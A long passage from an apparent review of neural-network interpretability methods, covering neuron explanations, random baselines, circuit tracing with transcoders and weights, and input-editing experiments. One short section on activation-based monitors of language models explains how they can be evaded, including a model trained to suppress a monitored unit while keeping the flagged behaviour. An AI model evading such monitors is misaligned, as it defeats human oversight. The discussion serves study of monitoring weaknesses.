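Inputs from a different source may contain the missing combinations. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer of the language model BERT. The sentences from Quora questions were about the meanings of songs. Those from Wikipedia were about historical events and began with a date. Those from novels described someone pulling a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket.

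Bolukbasi and colleagues used about 625,000 sentences from four collections. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern they found.

| Set of ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Most activating for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Most activating for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random | 29 | 14% |

A random direction is an arbitrary weighted sum of the layer's 768 values. These directions produced patterns as often as real neurons did, so a clear pattern is not evidence that the network uses a neuron to represent something. Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

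Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this to three sources. First, the annotators made mistakes. Second, BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble each other. Third, the collections differ so much that a simple classifier can tell from the activations which one a sentence came from. For each neuron, the researchers also checked whether particular words became steadily more common or rarer as the activation rose. This was true of 27.0% of neuron-word pairs in the novels and 22.7% in the Wikipedia passages, but only 7.4% showed a steady trend in both.

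The study examined top-activating sentences, not held-out predictions, but it suggests how a held-out test could mislead. If a researcher had explained neuron 221 as "questions about the meaning of songs" and tested that on other Quora questions, the explanation might have done well. Testing it on Wikipedia sentences would have revealed the error, because the neuron activates strongly there on sentences unrelated to songs.

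How well a proxy predicts activations in a new dataset depends on how the correlations change. When a = 2D and the correlation between D and P is 0.9, the regression on P alone predicts 1.8P. If the correlation falls to 0.5 in a second dataset, the R² of those predictions falls from 0.81 to 0.09, while a regression on D still predicts a perfectly.

In the missing-driver case, a second dataset can reverse or reinforce the ranking of the two regressions. The table uses the coefficients from the original data without refitting them, and only the correlation between P and the missing driver E changes.

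| Correlation between P and E | R² of the correct regression, D alone | R² of the wrong regression, D and P |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (original data) | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

A drop in R² on new data suggests that the fit relied on a correlation that has changed, although a curved response can also cause a drop. A stable R² is good evidence for an explanation if the new dataset separates features that occurred together in the old one, as photographs of planes in hangars separate planes from sky. A second collection of holiday photographs would provide almost no evidence. Choosing inputs this way is close to an experiment, but the researcher doesn't control what else is in the pictures, and photographs of hangars also contain floors, lamps and doors.

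### Networks with random weights

High scores may also come from the text and the method of analysis rather than from what the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by scoring explanations of untrained networks.

Heap and colleagues studied sparse autoencoders like those in Zhang's Othello study. These are small networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few sparse units. They trained the autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. In a further control, they kept the trained weights but gave the model fresh random numbers for every token, so a repeated word had a different input each time.

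A language model wrote explanations for 100 units from each autoencoder. Given passages with certain tokens marked, it then judged whether the marks showed where a unit with that explanation would activate. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. For the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones.

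Many explanations from the random networks may be true. One unit fired on the word "tasks" and another on "small". A network with random weights still turns each word into its own pattern of numbers, and an autoencoder can find these patterns. The word then does cause the unit to fire, so the high score doesn't come from a proxy. Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score doesn't show that anyone has found something the network learned.

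The trained and random models did differ on another measure, which records whether a unit's activation is concentrated on one token or spread over many. In the trained models, the activation became more spread out in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, it stayed concentrated on one or a few tokens.

Some of the explanations also attribute much more abstract concepts to units than their examples support. One unit in a random network activated most strongly on "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The explainer described the unit as responding to nouns for people or entities that possess or have authority over something. A reader who saw only that description might believe the network had a concept of authority.

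In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact, kept some of the autoencoder's weights at or close to random values, and trained the rest. The explanations scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so that they could check which ones autoencoders recovered. In the more realistic of two versions, where some features were much rarer than others, all four types of autoencoder reproduced 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mostly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore approximate the data well without finding most of the features that produced it.

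A random baseline takes little compute and should be routine. It shows how much of a score is possible without any learning, so only the part above the baseline needs an explanation. But a trained neuron that responds to sky might score far above its random counterpart even when it is mislabeled "plane".

### Validation and identification

Researchers disagree about how much these limits should restrict what papers claim. Joshi and colleagues place explanation scores on the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder. They give the example of activations that accurately predict when a language model will refuse a request. Earlier layers might represent some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal, in which case changing the activations might not change whether the model refuses.

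Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 papers to see how often claims go beyond their evidence. They compared the rung that each method reaches with the rung that the wording suggests, and found that roughly half of the claims can be read as stronger than the evidence. This result depends on how the verbs are read. If researchers write that a layer "encodes" a concept but mean only that the concept can be predicted from it, the mismatch is in the wording. Joshi and colleagues attribute the pattern more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings.

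Lin and Liu (2026) set a stricter standard in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. They borrow a convention from economics, where anyone who claims a causal effect has to state the assumptions under which the data identify it. They argue that interpretability papers tend to report a validation score instead, and that validation does not establish identification.

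Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers and found none with a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five papers treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without distinguishing the two, and three did so in part. The other two, both critiques of existing methods, kept them separate. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and one person did the coding, so the counts illustrate the problem but do not measure how common it is.

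Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers, and the coders again found no section on identification assumptions. But they worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely show a section in the body of a paper, so this is weak evidence that the papers had no such section. The coders also judged that 19 to 26 of the papers substituted validation for identification, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements.

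The argument doesn't depend on the counts. The regression on P alone has a stable R² of 0.81 on new data even though P is the wrong feature, which shows that a regression can pass validation without identifying the right one. Lin and Liu want authors to say whether a claim is causal, list the assumptions behind it, test at least one, and explain what would change if that assumption failed. For a regression on named concepts, the assumptions would include that every driver is either among the features or unrelated to them, that errors in the scores are small, and that the response has the assumed shape. Stating them would take a paragraph, and readers would immediately see which one to doubt. Lin and Liu concede that such sections could become boilerplate.

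### When prediction is enough

Some researchers reply that they don't need to identify causes. Lin and Liu mention the view that interpretability is engineering, and they exempt papers that make no causal claims. Joshi and colleagues discuss a 2025 argument by Neel Nanda and others for a pragmatic approach. In this approach, researchers choose test tasks where success would bring them closer to a practical goal, and they judge methods by the results.

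Accurate prediction on new data is enough for some uses. Suppose an archive uses unit 150 to flag its photographs of planes. If the flags are correct often enough, the archive can rely on them even if the unit is responding to the open sky in those photographs. Monitoring a language model with an internal unit can work in the same way. The operator needs the unit to be active when a certain kind of text appears and inactive otherwise, and a held-out test measures whether it is. Joshi and colleagues agree that simple classification requires less identification than steering a model or editing what it knows.

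The test inputs have to resemble the ones the monitor will receive, including how often the target occurs. A monitor that catches 90% of dangerous requests and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones is 90% accurate, but if one request in 1,000 is dangerous, fewer than 1% of its flags will be correct. In a test with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless requests, 90% of its flags would be correct. Anyone who knows the true rate can calculate the lower figure from the test results.

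A monitor that relies on a correlation may also stop working if someone has a reason to break that correlation. If people learn that a unit responds to certain words that usually accompany dangerous requests, they can leave out those words. Training the model to keep the unit's activation low creates a similar problem, since the model may stop activating the unit but keep the behaviour the monitor was meant to detect. Held-out data from before either change can't show how well the monitor will work afterwards.

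Joshi and colleagues object to the pragmatic view, arguing that success on a test task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also pass the test but fail in practice. They cite research in which classifiers built on sparse autoencoders failed when the data changed. A pragmatist can answer that a more varied test would solve the problem, and often it will. But choosing the variations well requires some idea of what the monitor might be responding to.

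An operator can also keep checking a monitor against newly labelled cases. If a hospital used the X-ray neuron to flag cloudy lungs and then changed its markings, these checks would show a drop in accuracy, provided doctors had independently reviewed enough images. Someone who knew that the neuron responds to the markings could have predicted the failure before the change.

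## What can be read from the weights without intervening

Evidence can be non-interventional without being correlational. A network computes its activations from its weights, and anyone with a copy of the network can read them without changing anything. For a simple neuron, the rule is

input = b + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + w₃u₃ + …

The neuron's input is a constant b plus the sum of the products wu, where u is the activation of an upstream unit and w is the weight on that unit. The neuron's activation equals this input if it is positive, and 0 otherwise. Each product wu is the upstream unit's direct contribution to the input. Because the sum is exact, nobody has to estimate these contributions.

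Suppose a neuron has three upstream units, which respond to wings, tube-shaped bodies and open sky. Their weights are 1, 1 and 0, and the bias b is −1, so the neuron fires only when the wing and body units are both on. The probing dataset contains four kinds of picture in equal numbers.

| Picture | Wing unit | Body unit | Sky unit | Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bird on a lawn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
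| Submarine in a dock | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Plane in flight | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron's activation has a correlation of 0.58 with the wing unit, 0.58 with the body unit and 1 with the sky unit. A regression on all three gives sky a coefficient of 1 and the others 0, which is the only perfect fit (R² = 1). Yet the sky unit contributes nothing to the neuron. As with lasso on the Othello neurons, a weighted sum can't represent "wing and body", so the regression uses sky instead.

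Regressing the neuron's input, before the cut-off at zero, on the upstream activations would recover the true weights here. If two upstream units had identical activations in every picture, the regression would not reveal which one the neuron uses, but the weights still would.

The rule holds for any values of the upstream units, including combinations no picture has produced, so it gives the results of experiments nobody has run. For example, switching off the sky unit while the network processes the picture of the plane would leave the activation at 1, and switching off the wing unit would lower it to 0.

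### Curve detectors

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) studied ten neurons in the image network InceptionV1 that respond to curves, each preferring a different range of orientations. One of them, neuron 379 in layer 3b, could easily be mistaken for a clock detector, because many of the pictures that activate it most show clocks. The researchers multiplied the previous layer's activations by the neuron's weights and generated images of what the contributing neurons respond to. These images showed curves. They also revealed faint curves that one of the researchers had missed while sorting more than 800 pictures by hand.

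In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used the weights to work out how the network builds curve detectors from earlier neurons that detect lines and edges. They then wrote a program that set the weights of a new network without training it. When they showed both networks drawings of curves with a range of radii and orientations, the new network's neurons responded approximately as the trained ones did.

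The handmade weights came from an account of how the network works, whereas a regression might have matched the activations just as well without one. The match is good evidence that this account is enough to build a curve detector. It is weaker evidence about what else the natural neurons respond to, because the comparison covered only drawn curves.

### Contributions in a transformer

In a transformer, a neuron can receive contributions from every earlier layer. They travel through the internal vector to which every layer adds, as in OthelloGPT. This running sum is called the residual stream, and each token has its own. Since the stream is a sum, a neuron's input is also a sum, with one part for each earlier unit:

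direct contribution = activation of the earlier unit × (d · e)

Here d is the vector that the earlier unit adds to the stream per unit of activation, and e is the later neuron's list of input weights. Their product d · e, often called a virtual weight, is the same for every text. If d is (1, 2) and e is (3, −1), the product is 3 − 2 = 1, so an activation of 4 contributes 4 to the later neuron's input. Singh and colleagues used the same kind of product to check the Othello rules against the neurons' weights.

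The direct contribution leaves out everything in between. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from contributions that attention heads carry between tokens and from indirect contributions that pass through other units. Indirect paths are hard to follow through ordinary neurons because there are so many neurons, each applies a nonlinear activation function, and many respond to several unrelated things.

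A transcoder is meant to make these paths easier to follow. It is a wide, sparse substitute for one layer of neurons, like those that Zhang trained for the Othello model. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train it to minimise

‖layer's output − transcoder's output‖² + λ × (sum of the units' activations)

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a set of activations, whereas a transcoder is trained to reproduce what a layer does to its input. A transcoder's units also have fixed virtual weights between them. An experiment on one sentence might show that a unit for Polish surnames activates a later unit, but not whether English surnames would activate it too. Researchers can find that out from the virtual weights without searching for the right sentences.

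Dunefsky and colleagues tested how far this approach can go in nine blind case studies of GPT-2 small. They picked transcoder units at random and tried to work out what each one responds to without seeing the text that activates it. They could use anything they could calculate from the weights, as well as activations on text whose words were hidden from them.

Dunefsky and colleagues studied one unit in layer 8, starting from a token that activated it strongly. The units contributing from that token had their largest weights on semicolons. The previous token contributed a unit with large weights on years such as 1973 and 1967, the token before that contributed a surname unit, and an earlier token contributed a unit for opening brackets. They guessed that the layer 8 unit fires on semicolons in academic citations. When they then looked at the text, the top examples included "(Poeck, 1969;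 Rinn, 1984)".

This is much better evidence than a description written after reading the examples, because the researchers could have been clearly wrong. But they acknowledge that a few case studies don't replace a systematic test.

They also studied how the model continues "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. They looked for the early units with the strongest fixed connections, through one attention head, to units in layer 10. Two-digit numbers were among the tokens with the largest weights on those early units, which would be unlikely by chance because only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers.

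All these calculations are exact for the transcoder, which only approximates the model. Ameisen and colleagues used a version whose units can write to all later layers. When they replaced all the neurons of an 18-layer model with their largest version, the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's in only half of the test cases. To study a single prompt, they add the missing part back as error terms. This corrects the totals, but nobody knows what the error terms represent.

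### Neuron circuits in Llama 3.1-8B

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues traced contributions between the original neurons of Llama 3.1-8B, without using substitutes. These neurons are more complicated than the one in the plane example because each activation is the product of two weighted sums, one of which first passes through a curve.

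For a given input, the researchers hold three things at their recorded values: where each attention head looks, the factor by which the model rescales the residual stream, and the factor that bends the curve. Only sums and products remain. Where two quantities multiply each other, each gets half the credit, so that the contributions still add up to the right total. The score for a neuron is then

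attribution = activation × slope of the output with respect to that activation

A single backward pass, the same procedure used to adjust weights during training, computes the slopes for all neurons. A similar formula, with a later neuron in place of the output, gives one neuron's contribution to another.

Arora and colleagues tested the method on the choice between singular and plural verbs. For example, the model should continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". For each of four sentence types, they calculated attributions on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the results on 40 others. They kept the neurons with the highest attributions and set the rest to their average values. Keeping about 200 of the model's roughly 460,000 neurons preserved almost all of its preference for the right verb.

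They also tested individual connections among the top 1,000 neurons. A circuit with about 100,000 of these connections kept more than 80% of the preference. Choosing connections by their direct contributions alone worked better than also counting effects that pass through other neurons.

The attributions require no intervention, but these tests do. Like other ablations, the tests show which neurons matter for the output, not what makes those neurons fire.

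In another example, the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, so it has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The method selected 257 neurons, and the researchers sorted 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group led the model to name the capitals of other states.

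Other researchers had used transcoders to find similar groups in a different model, so the pattern is less likely to be an accident of one method. But leaving out 234 neurons, partly because their descriptions were less meaningful, makes the circuit look tidier than it is.

Holding attention fixed also hides some causes. Ameisen and colleagues studied how a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In their diagram, the word "National" has almost no influence. They suspect that it mainly affects which tokens the attention heads attend to, which their method holds fixed. The rescaling factor also depends on everything in the residual stream, so one unit can weaken another's contribution without any direct connection to the neuron. On a recorded input, the contributions still add up correctly, but they may not predict what would happen if an upstream unit changed.

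### Large weights that do little

A weight's size is a poor guide to how much the upstream unit affects the neuron. If a unit has a weight of 10 but its activation has a standard deviation of only 0.01, it moves the neuron's input by about 0.1. A unit with a weight of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 moves it ten times as much. A unit whose activation never varies just adds a constant to the input, whatever its weight.

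Transformers also have large virtual weights between units that are never active together. Far more units write to the residual stream than it has dimensions, so the units' directions overlap and produce connections that serve no purpose. For example, Ameisen and colleagues examined a unit that makes the model name a game and found that many of its strongest connections were to units with no clear relation to games.

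They therefore multiplied each virtual weight by a measure of how strongly the two units fire together:

adjusted weight = (d · e) × average(a_source × a_target) / average(a_target)

After the correction, many more of the top connections made sense, but it also makes the ranking depend partly on correlation. Although a proxy with a weight of exactly zero still scores zero, virtual weights are rarely exactly zero, and a proxy with a tiny weight can move up the list because it usually fires with the target. Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small weights received high adjusted values.

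Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, examined the problem in a single-layer transformer. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to the model's output makes "utions" more likely as the next token. But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, so this connection can only make the predictions worse, though other contributions to the output usually outweigh it.

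They also describe a transcoder unit that fires on line breaks in computer code. Attention to the surrounding code pushes the unit to fire at both line breaks and other blank characters, but strong negative weights on those other characters keep it silent there. The unit's largest positive weights come from token position, but position also reaches the unit through attention with the opposite sign, and the two contributions almost cancel. Looking only at the largest positive weights would therefore wrongly suggest that the unit responds mainly to where a token is.

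This model's 2.9 million parameters become about 331 million connections when written out as virtual weights. Turner and colleagues estimated each connection's effect on the output and removed the weakest 70%. This raised the model's loss by about 0.01, compared with a training loss of about 3.3. Removing the smallest weights instead raised the loss much more. The estimates used about 537 million tokens of training text, so even here the researchers needed recorded data to learn which weights mattered.

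### Where the names come from

The most serious limit is that the weights don't show what the upstream units respond to. In the plane example, they show that the neuron takes input from the first two units and not from the third, the sky unit. People usually decide that the first unit responds to wings by looking at the pictures that activate it most. If it actually responds to dark edges against a bright background, then sky in the picture does drive the neuron, through the unit labelled "wing", and the explanation is wrong even though the weight on the sky unit is zero.

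The Llama circuit has the same weakness. Its neuron descriptions came from an earlier project in which a language model wrote 20 candidates for each neuron and the researchers kept the one that best predicted its activations. The connections between neurons are based on the weights, but the labels are based on correlation, so a label could score well by describing only a proxy for what activates the neuron. Changing the "Texas" neurons tests only whether their label describes their effect on the output.

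One solution is to trace the contributions back to the input, where we know what each element is. This is feasible for the curve neurons because they are close to the pixels. In a language model, the trace can end at tokens. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) automates this for transcoder units with a method called WeightLens. It starts with the tokens that have unusually large weights on a unit and adds the tokens that describe strongly connected units in earlier layers. It then runs each candidate token through the model on its own and keeps those that activate the unit.

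The last step, a small experiment on the input, is necessary because tokens with large direct weights on a unit may not activate it. For example, one unit in Gemma-2-2B responds to variants of the word "all", but the tokens with the largest direct weights on it include "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activate it. Its signal comes partly from an earlier unit that responds to "all".

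WeightLens produced a description with at least one confirmed token for 58.8% of units in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. In tests on Gemma, these descriptions were about as clear as, or clearer than, ones written from activations, but covered less of what activates the units. The method can't describe a unit that needs a particular context, because it tests each token alone. For example, one unit responds to plotting code and has a strong connection from an earlier unit for "plots" and "plotted", but neither word activates it by itself. The method kept only "receptor" for this unit, which is correct but leaves out the plotting code.

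### Structure in the data and structure in the model

Some researchers argue that studying activations alone is likely to reveal structure in the data that the network doesn't use. Suppose a network adds two numbers, x and y, and y happens to equal x² in every recorded input. The network's activations will trace a parabola because of the data, although the network would add any other pair of numbers in the same way. A researcher who looks only at the activations may wrongly conclude that the network represents squares. This can easily happen with real networks, as when Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns along random directions in BERT.

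The weights also provide evidence about which units to use when describing a layer's activations. Suppose a layer represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder can describe each object with one active unit ("red square") or two ("red" and "square"). The penalty on active units is lower for the first description, although the second matches how the later layers use the information. This mistake can't be detected from that layer's activations alone, because the evidence is in the later layers' weights. Transcoders partly fix this because they learn from what a layer does to its input. Some researchers want to break the weights themselves into parts, without first looking for units in the activations.

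One argument for activation-based methods is that some large weights do nothing. The weights contain every connection the network could use, and researchers need recorded activations to find out which ones it uses on real inputs. There are also far more weights than activations. Even for the one-layer model, Turner and colleagues estimate that tens of millions of helpful connections would remain after all the others were removed.

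A stronger objection is that weights have no meaning apart from the inputs. The plane neuron fires when two units are both on, and a neuron in a spam filter could have the same weights. The argument against relying on activations alone seems right, but it doesn't follow that weights alone would be enough. Someone still has to look at pictures to find out that a unit responds to wings, and the most informative pictures are pairs that differ only in whether they contain wings.

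## Experiments that change one feature of the input

The most direct way to find out whether a feature drives a neuron is to change that feature in the input, keep everything else the same and record the activation. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, raise a question that a collection of photographs can't easily answer: does a neuron recognise planes, or only planes in the sky? An experimenter can answer it with four versions of one scene. Suppose that an invented neuron has these activations:

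| | Sky | No sky |
|---|---|---|
| Plane | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| No plane | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Adding the plane raises the activation by 4.7 and adding the sky raises it by 0.2, whether or not the other feature is present. Both features causally affect the activation, but the plane's effect is more than twenty times as large.

In natural photographs, the two features would look almost equally important. Suppose 49% of the photographs show both, 49% show neither, 1% show only a plane and 1% show only sky. A regression on plane alone then gives a coefficient of 4.89, and a regression on sky alone gives 4.71. A regression on both would recover 4.7 and 0.2 if the list of features and the scores are good enough, but all the evidence for separating them would come from the 2% of photographs that show only one.

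Now suppose the experimenter tosses one coin to decide whether a scene gets a plane and another to decide whether it gets sky, so that all four combinations are equally common. The average activation is 2.65 with sky and 2.45 without, so the same regression on sky alone now gives the true effect, 0.2, even though it still omits the plane. A coefficient includes the effects of any omitted feature that tends to accompany its own. Because the coin toss for sky is unrelated to the plane, the scene's brightness and any unknown causes of the activation, their effects cancel out over many scenes.

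Random assignment doesn't make the regression a good description of every neuron. Suppose another neuron responds only to planes in the sky, with activations of 5.0 for both, 0.3 for either one alone and 0.1 for neither. The regression gives each feature a coefficient of 2.45, which is the average of a large effect (4.7 when the other feature is present) and a tiny one (0.2 when it is absent). Both averages are correct, but neither describes any actual picture. It is better to report all four activations, or to add a term for the combination:

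activation = 0.1 + 0.2 × plane + 0.2 × sky + 4.5 × plane × sky

Because the network has no noise, four versions of a scene are enough to measure the effect of the edits exactly for that scene. The effect may differ in other scenes, so the experimenter has to repeat the edits on many of them.

La Rosa and colleagues use a related test that hides everything in the picture except the labelled concept. They compare the neuron's activations for the masked and full pictures using cosine similarity, which ignores overall strength. If hiding the sky halved the activation at every position, the similarity would still be 1, so the test could miss a feature that strengthens the response without changing its pattern across positions.

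### Which models support causal readings

Neuroscientists have had to work out when a statistical model of their recordings supports conclusions about causes. In *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) distinguish encoding models, which predict brain activity from the experimental condition, from decoding models, which predict the condition from brain activity. They also consider whether the condition or the brain activity came first.

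| What comes first | Encoding model | Decoding model |
|---|---|---|
| The stimulus, such as a sound | Identifies the effects of the stimulus | Inconclusive |
| The brain activity, such as before a movement | Can rule out causes of the movement but not confirm them | Inconclusive |

Only an encoding model with a controlled stimulus can be interpreted causally without ambiguity. If a stimulus and a brain signal are statistically related, either the stimulus affects the signal, the signal affects the stimulus, or something else affects both. Choosing the stimulus at random rules out the last two possibilities.

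A decoding model's weights are poor evidence about what drives each neuron, and this also holds for artificial neurons. Suppose one neuron responds to planes and to brightness, and a second responds only to brightness. A model that predicts "plane" from both will subtract the second from the first, so the second neuron gets a large weight although planes don't affect it. If the second neuron is instead a noisy copy of the first, the model can give it no weight although planes do affect it. A linear probe is a decoding model, so its weights have this problem. A regression that predicts a neuron's activation from features is an encoding model.

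Weichwald and colleagues say their rules apply to any such model trained on experimental data. Ordinary photographs come before the activations and cause them, but this doesn't make a regression on those photographs causal, because it doesn't show which of their features matter. For example, if someone shows photographs with and without planes in random order, and the ones with planes activate the neuron more, the experiment doesn't show whether the planes or the skies around them are responsible.

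Their own experiment has a similar limitation. They recorded electrical brain activity from 18 men who were either resting or planning to reach for a target. The men were meant to rest when a screen showed an empty scene and plan when two patterned balls appeared in it, so any difference in brain activity could come partly from seeing the balls.

### Predicting the effect of a covered patch

Someone who knows what causes a unit to fire should be able to predict how an edit to the input will change the unit's activation. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski et al., 2021) used this idea to test feature visualisations, which are images an algorithm makes by starting from noise and repeatedly changing the pixels to raise a unit's activation. Advocates of feature visualisations believe they isolate what causes a unit to fire.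 The cause is harder to identify from photographs of dogs, for example, because they nearly always show the eyes and the face together.

Zimmermann and colleagues took photographs that strongly activate units of InceptionV1 and made two copies of each, covering a different part of each copy with a plain 90 × 90 pixel square. They placed one square where it lowered the unit's activation most and the other where it lowered it least. Participants studied nine reference pictures for the unit and chose the copy they thought would activate it more. The study involved 323 crowdworkers, and two of the researchers also did the task.

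| Reference pictures | Crowdworkers correct | Researchers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisations | 67% | 69% |
| Strongly activating photographs | 67% | 73% |
| A mixture of both | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Guessing would give 50%. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible gave 63%, as did always choosing the copy where the square covered the more uniform area. The visualisations therefore helped a little, but no more than photographs did.

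This is good evidence against relying on such pictures to explain a unit's activation, but the task can't measure very precise knowledge. If a large square hides a dog's eye and most of its face, someone who thinks the unit responds to eyes will choose the same copy as someone who thinks it responds to faces. An experimenter would have to edit only the eyes to distinguish between these explanations.

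### Agents that edit pictures

Making such edits by hand for thousands of neurons would take too long, so researchers have built AI agents that propose explanations and run experiments to test them. One of these agents, MAIA, studied a neuron that, according to MIT, might have responded to facial expressions, chins or neckties. When MAIA added a bow tie to a picture of a face, the neuron's activation rose. Tamar Rott Shaham, one of MAIA's developers, says the approach makes it possible to "determine the specific cause of the neuron's activity".

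The edit is better evidence than any number of photographs of people in ties, because it kept the face in the picture. But it doesn't show that the neuron responds to ties specifically. A dark, symmetrical shape under the chin might have had the same effect, which could be tested by putting a scarf or a plain dark patch in the same place.

Researchers still use this design. In *AnyBottle* (2026), a MAIA agent that labels visual concepts can retrieve the most activating photographs, generate new pictures, edit existing ones and measure the activations. Its instructions recommend one to three prompts or edits at a time, and it has to reach a conclusion after 25 rounds. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) applies similar agents to neurons in the visual system of monkeys. The agents experiment on "digital twins", computer models that predict the neurons' responses, so the results depend on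 how accurate those models are.

Some methods generate new pictures instead of editing existing ones. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) generate pictures from a proposed concept and count how many activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of the probing dataset does. For one neuron in the image network ResNet-18, the concepts proposed from photographs included "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Of the pictures generated from the first concept, 26% passed this cut-off, compared with 98% for the second.

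Across the ResNet-50 neurons that Ji and colleagues studied, the average rate was 86% for their method and 58% for CLIP-Dissect. Part of this lead comes from the scoring, because they discard explanations with below-average results and then recalculate the average. Without that step, their method averaged 73%. The rate was lower for a network trained on satellite images than for one trained on ordinary scenes (75% against 84%), probably because the generated pictures didn't look like views from above.

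A more basic problem is that picture generators learn from photographs. A generator asked for a plane will usually add sky, so a neuron that responded only to sky could get a high rate for "plane". Using newly generated pictures prevents an explanation from succeeding because of accidents in the probing dataset, but the new pictures can still contain correlations found in most photographs.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, an agent that studies the output scores of whole image models rather than single neurons. After reaching a conclusion, SAIA tests it on new pictures of the same object with the suspected feature and a comparison group without it, and starts again if the scores don't differ enough. Li and colleagues evaluated SAIA on 130 models in which they had planted a known dependence,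 including a bird detector that gives lower scores when there is no beach.

SAIA was also tested on ten models built to depend on two features. In five of them, both features were required, such as a bench that is wooden and on a beach, and SAIA found both in 80% of cases. In the other five, either feature was enough, and SAIA found both in only 20%. A MAIA-style agent never found both. With so few models the percentages are rough, but the difference makes sense. If either wood or a beach is enough, changing the material of a bench on a beach has no effect, so wood seems irrelevant. Testing all four combinations of material and setting would show that the score falls only when both wood and the beach are missing.

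### Minimal pairs in text

Text is easier to edit cleanly than a picture, because changing one word leaves the others exactly the same. The original and edited sentences form a minimal pair. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses agents to write such tests for sparse units in language models. Neuronpedia, a public website of automatically written explanations, described one unit as responding to English negative contractions ending in "n't". The agents found that "won't" and "don't" didn't activate it and concluded that it responds to "can't". Another unit responded to locks in computer code but not to door locks.

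Han and colleagues also had a language model write new sentences from each explanation and counted how many activated the unit to at least half of its highest recorded level. In layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20b, 67% of the sentences written from SAGE's explanations did so, compared with 12% for Neuronpedia's. In the same layer of Qwen3-4B, the two sets of explanations predicted activations on held-out text almost equally well, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.65, but 28% of the sentences written from SAGE's explanations reached the threshold, compared with 9% for Neuronpedia's. Explanations that predict activations about equally well can therefore differ considerably in how well they work for producing them.

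These results come from only ten units per layer. The sentence test also doesn't penalise explanations that are too narrow, like "dog" for the neuron that fires on pets. A fair test also needs sentences that should not activate the unit if the explanation is correct.

In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) use an agent to test and revise explanations of what activates a unit. For each proposed explanation, the agent writes 12 texts that should activate the unit and 12 matched texts that shouldn't, then uses the results to revise the explanation. They report that the revised explanation ranked above the original for 64%, 79% or 83% of units, depending on which language model ran the agent.

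Those percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because the agent could revise each explanation up to four times and any of the revisions could come first. If all five explanations were equally good, a revision would come first 80% of the time. Individual cases are more persuasive. For one unit, the original explanation was about technology and troubleshooting, and all four revisions added that the text was in informal French. Translating the same texts into English would directly test whether the French matters. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando note that language models are worse at writing informative tests for abstract or context-dependent features.

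### Edits that change too much

Randomly assigning which pictures get an edit can't correct for an edit that changes the wrong things. In the first plane example, removing the sky should lower the activation from 5.0 to 4.8. Suppose the editing tool also blurs the plane's outline, and this reduces the plane's effect by a tenth. The activation then falls to 4.33, so the sky's effect appears to be 0.67 instead of 0.2. Repeating the experiment on a thousand scenes would not remove this error.

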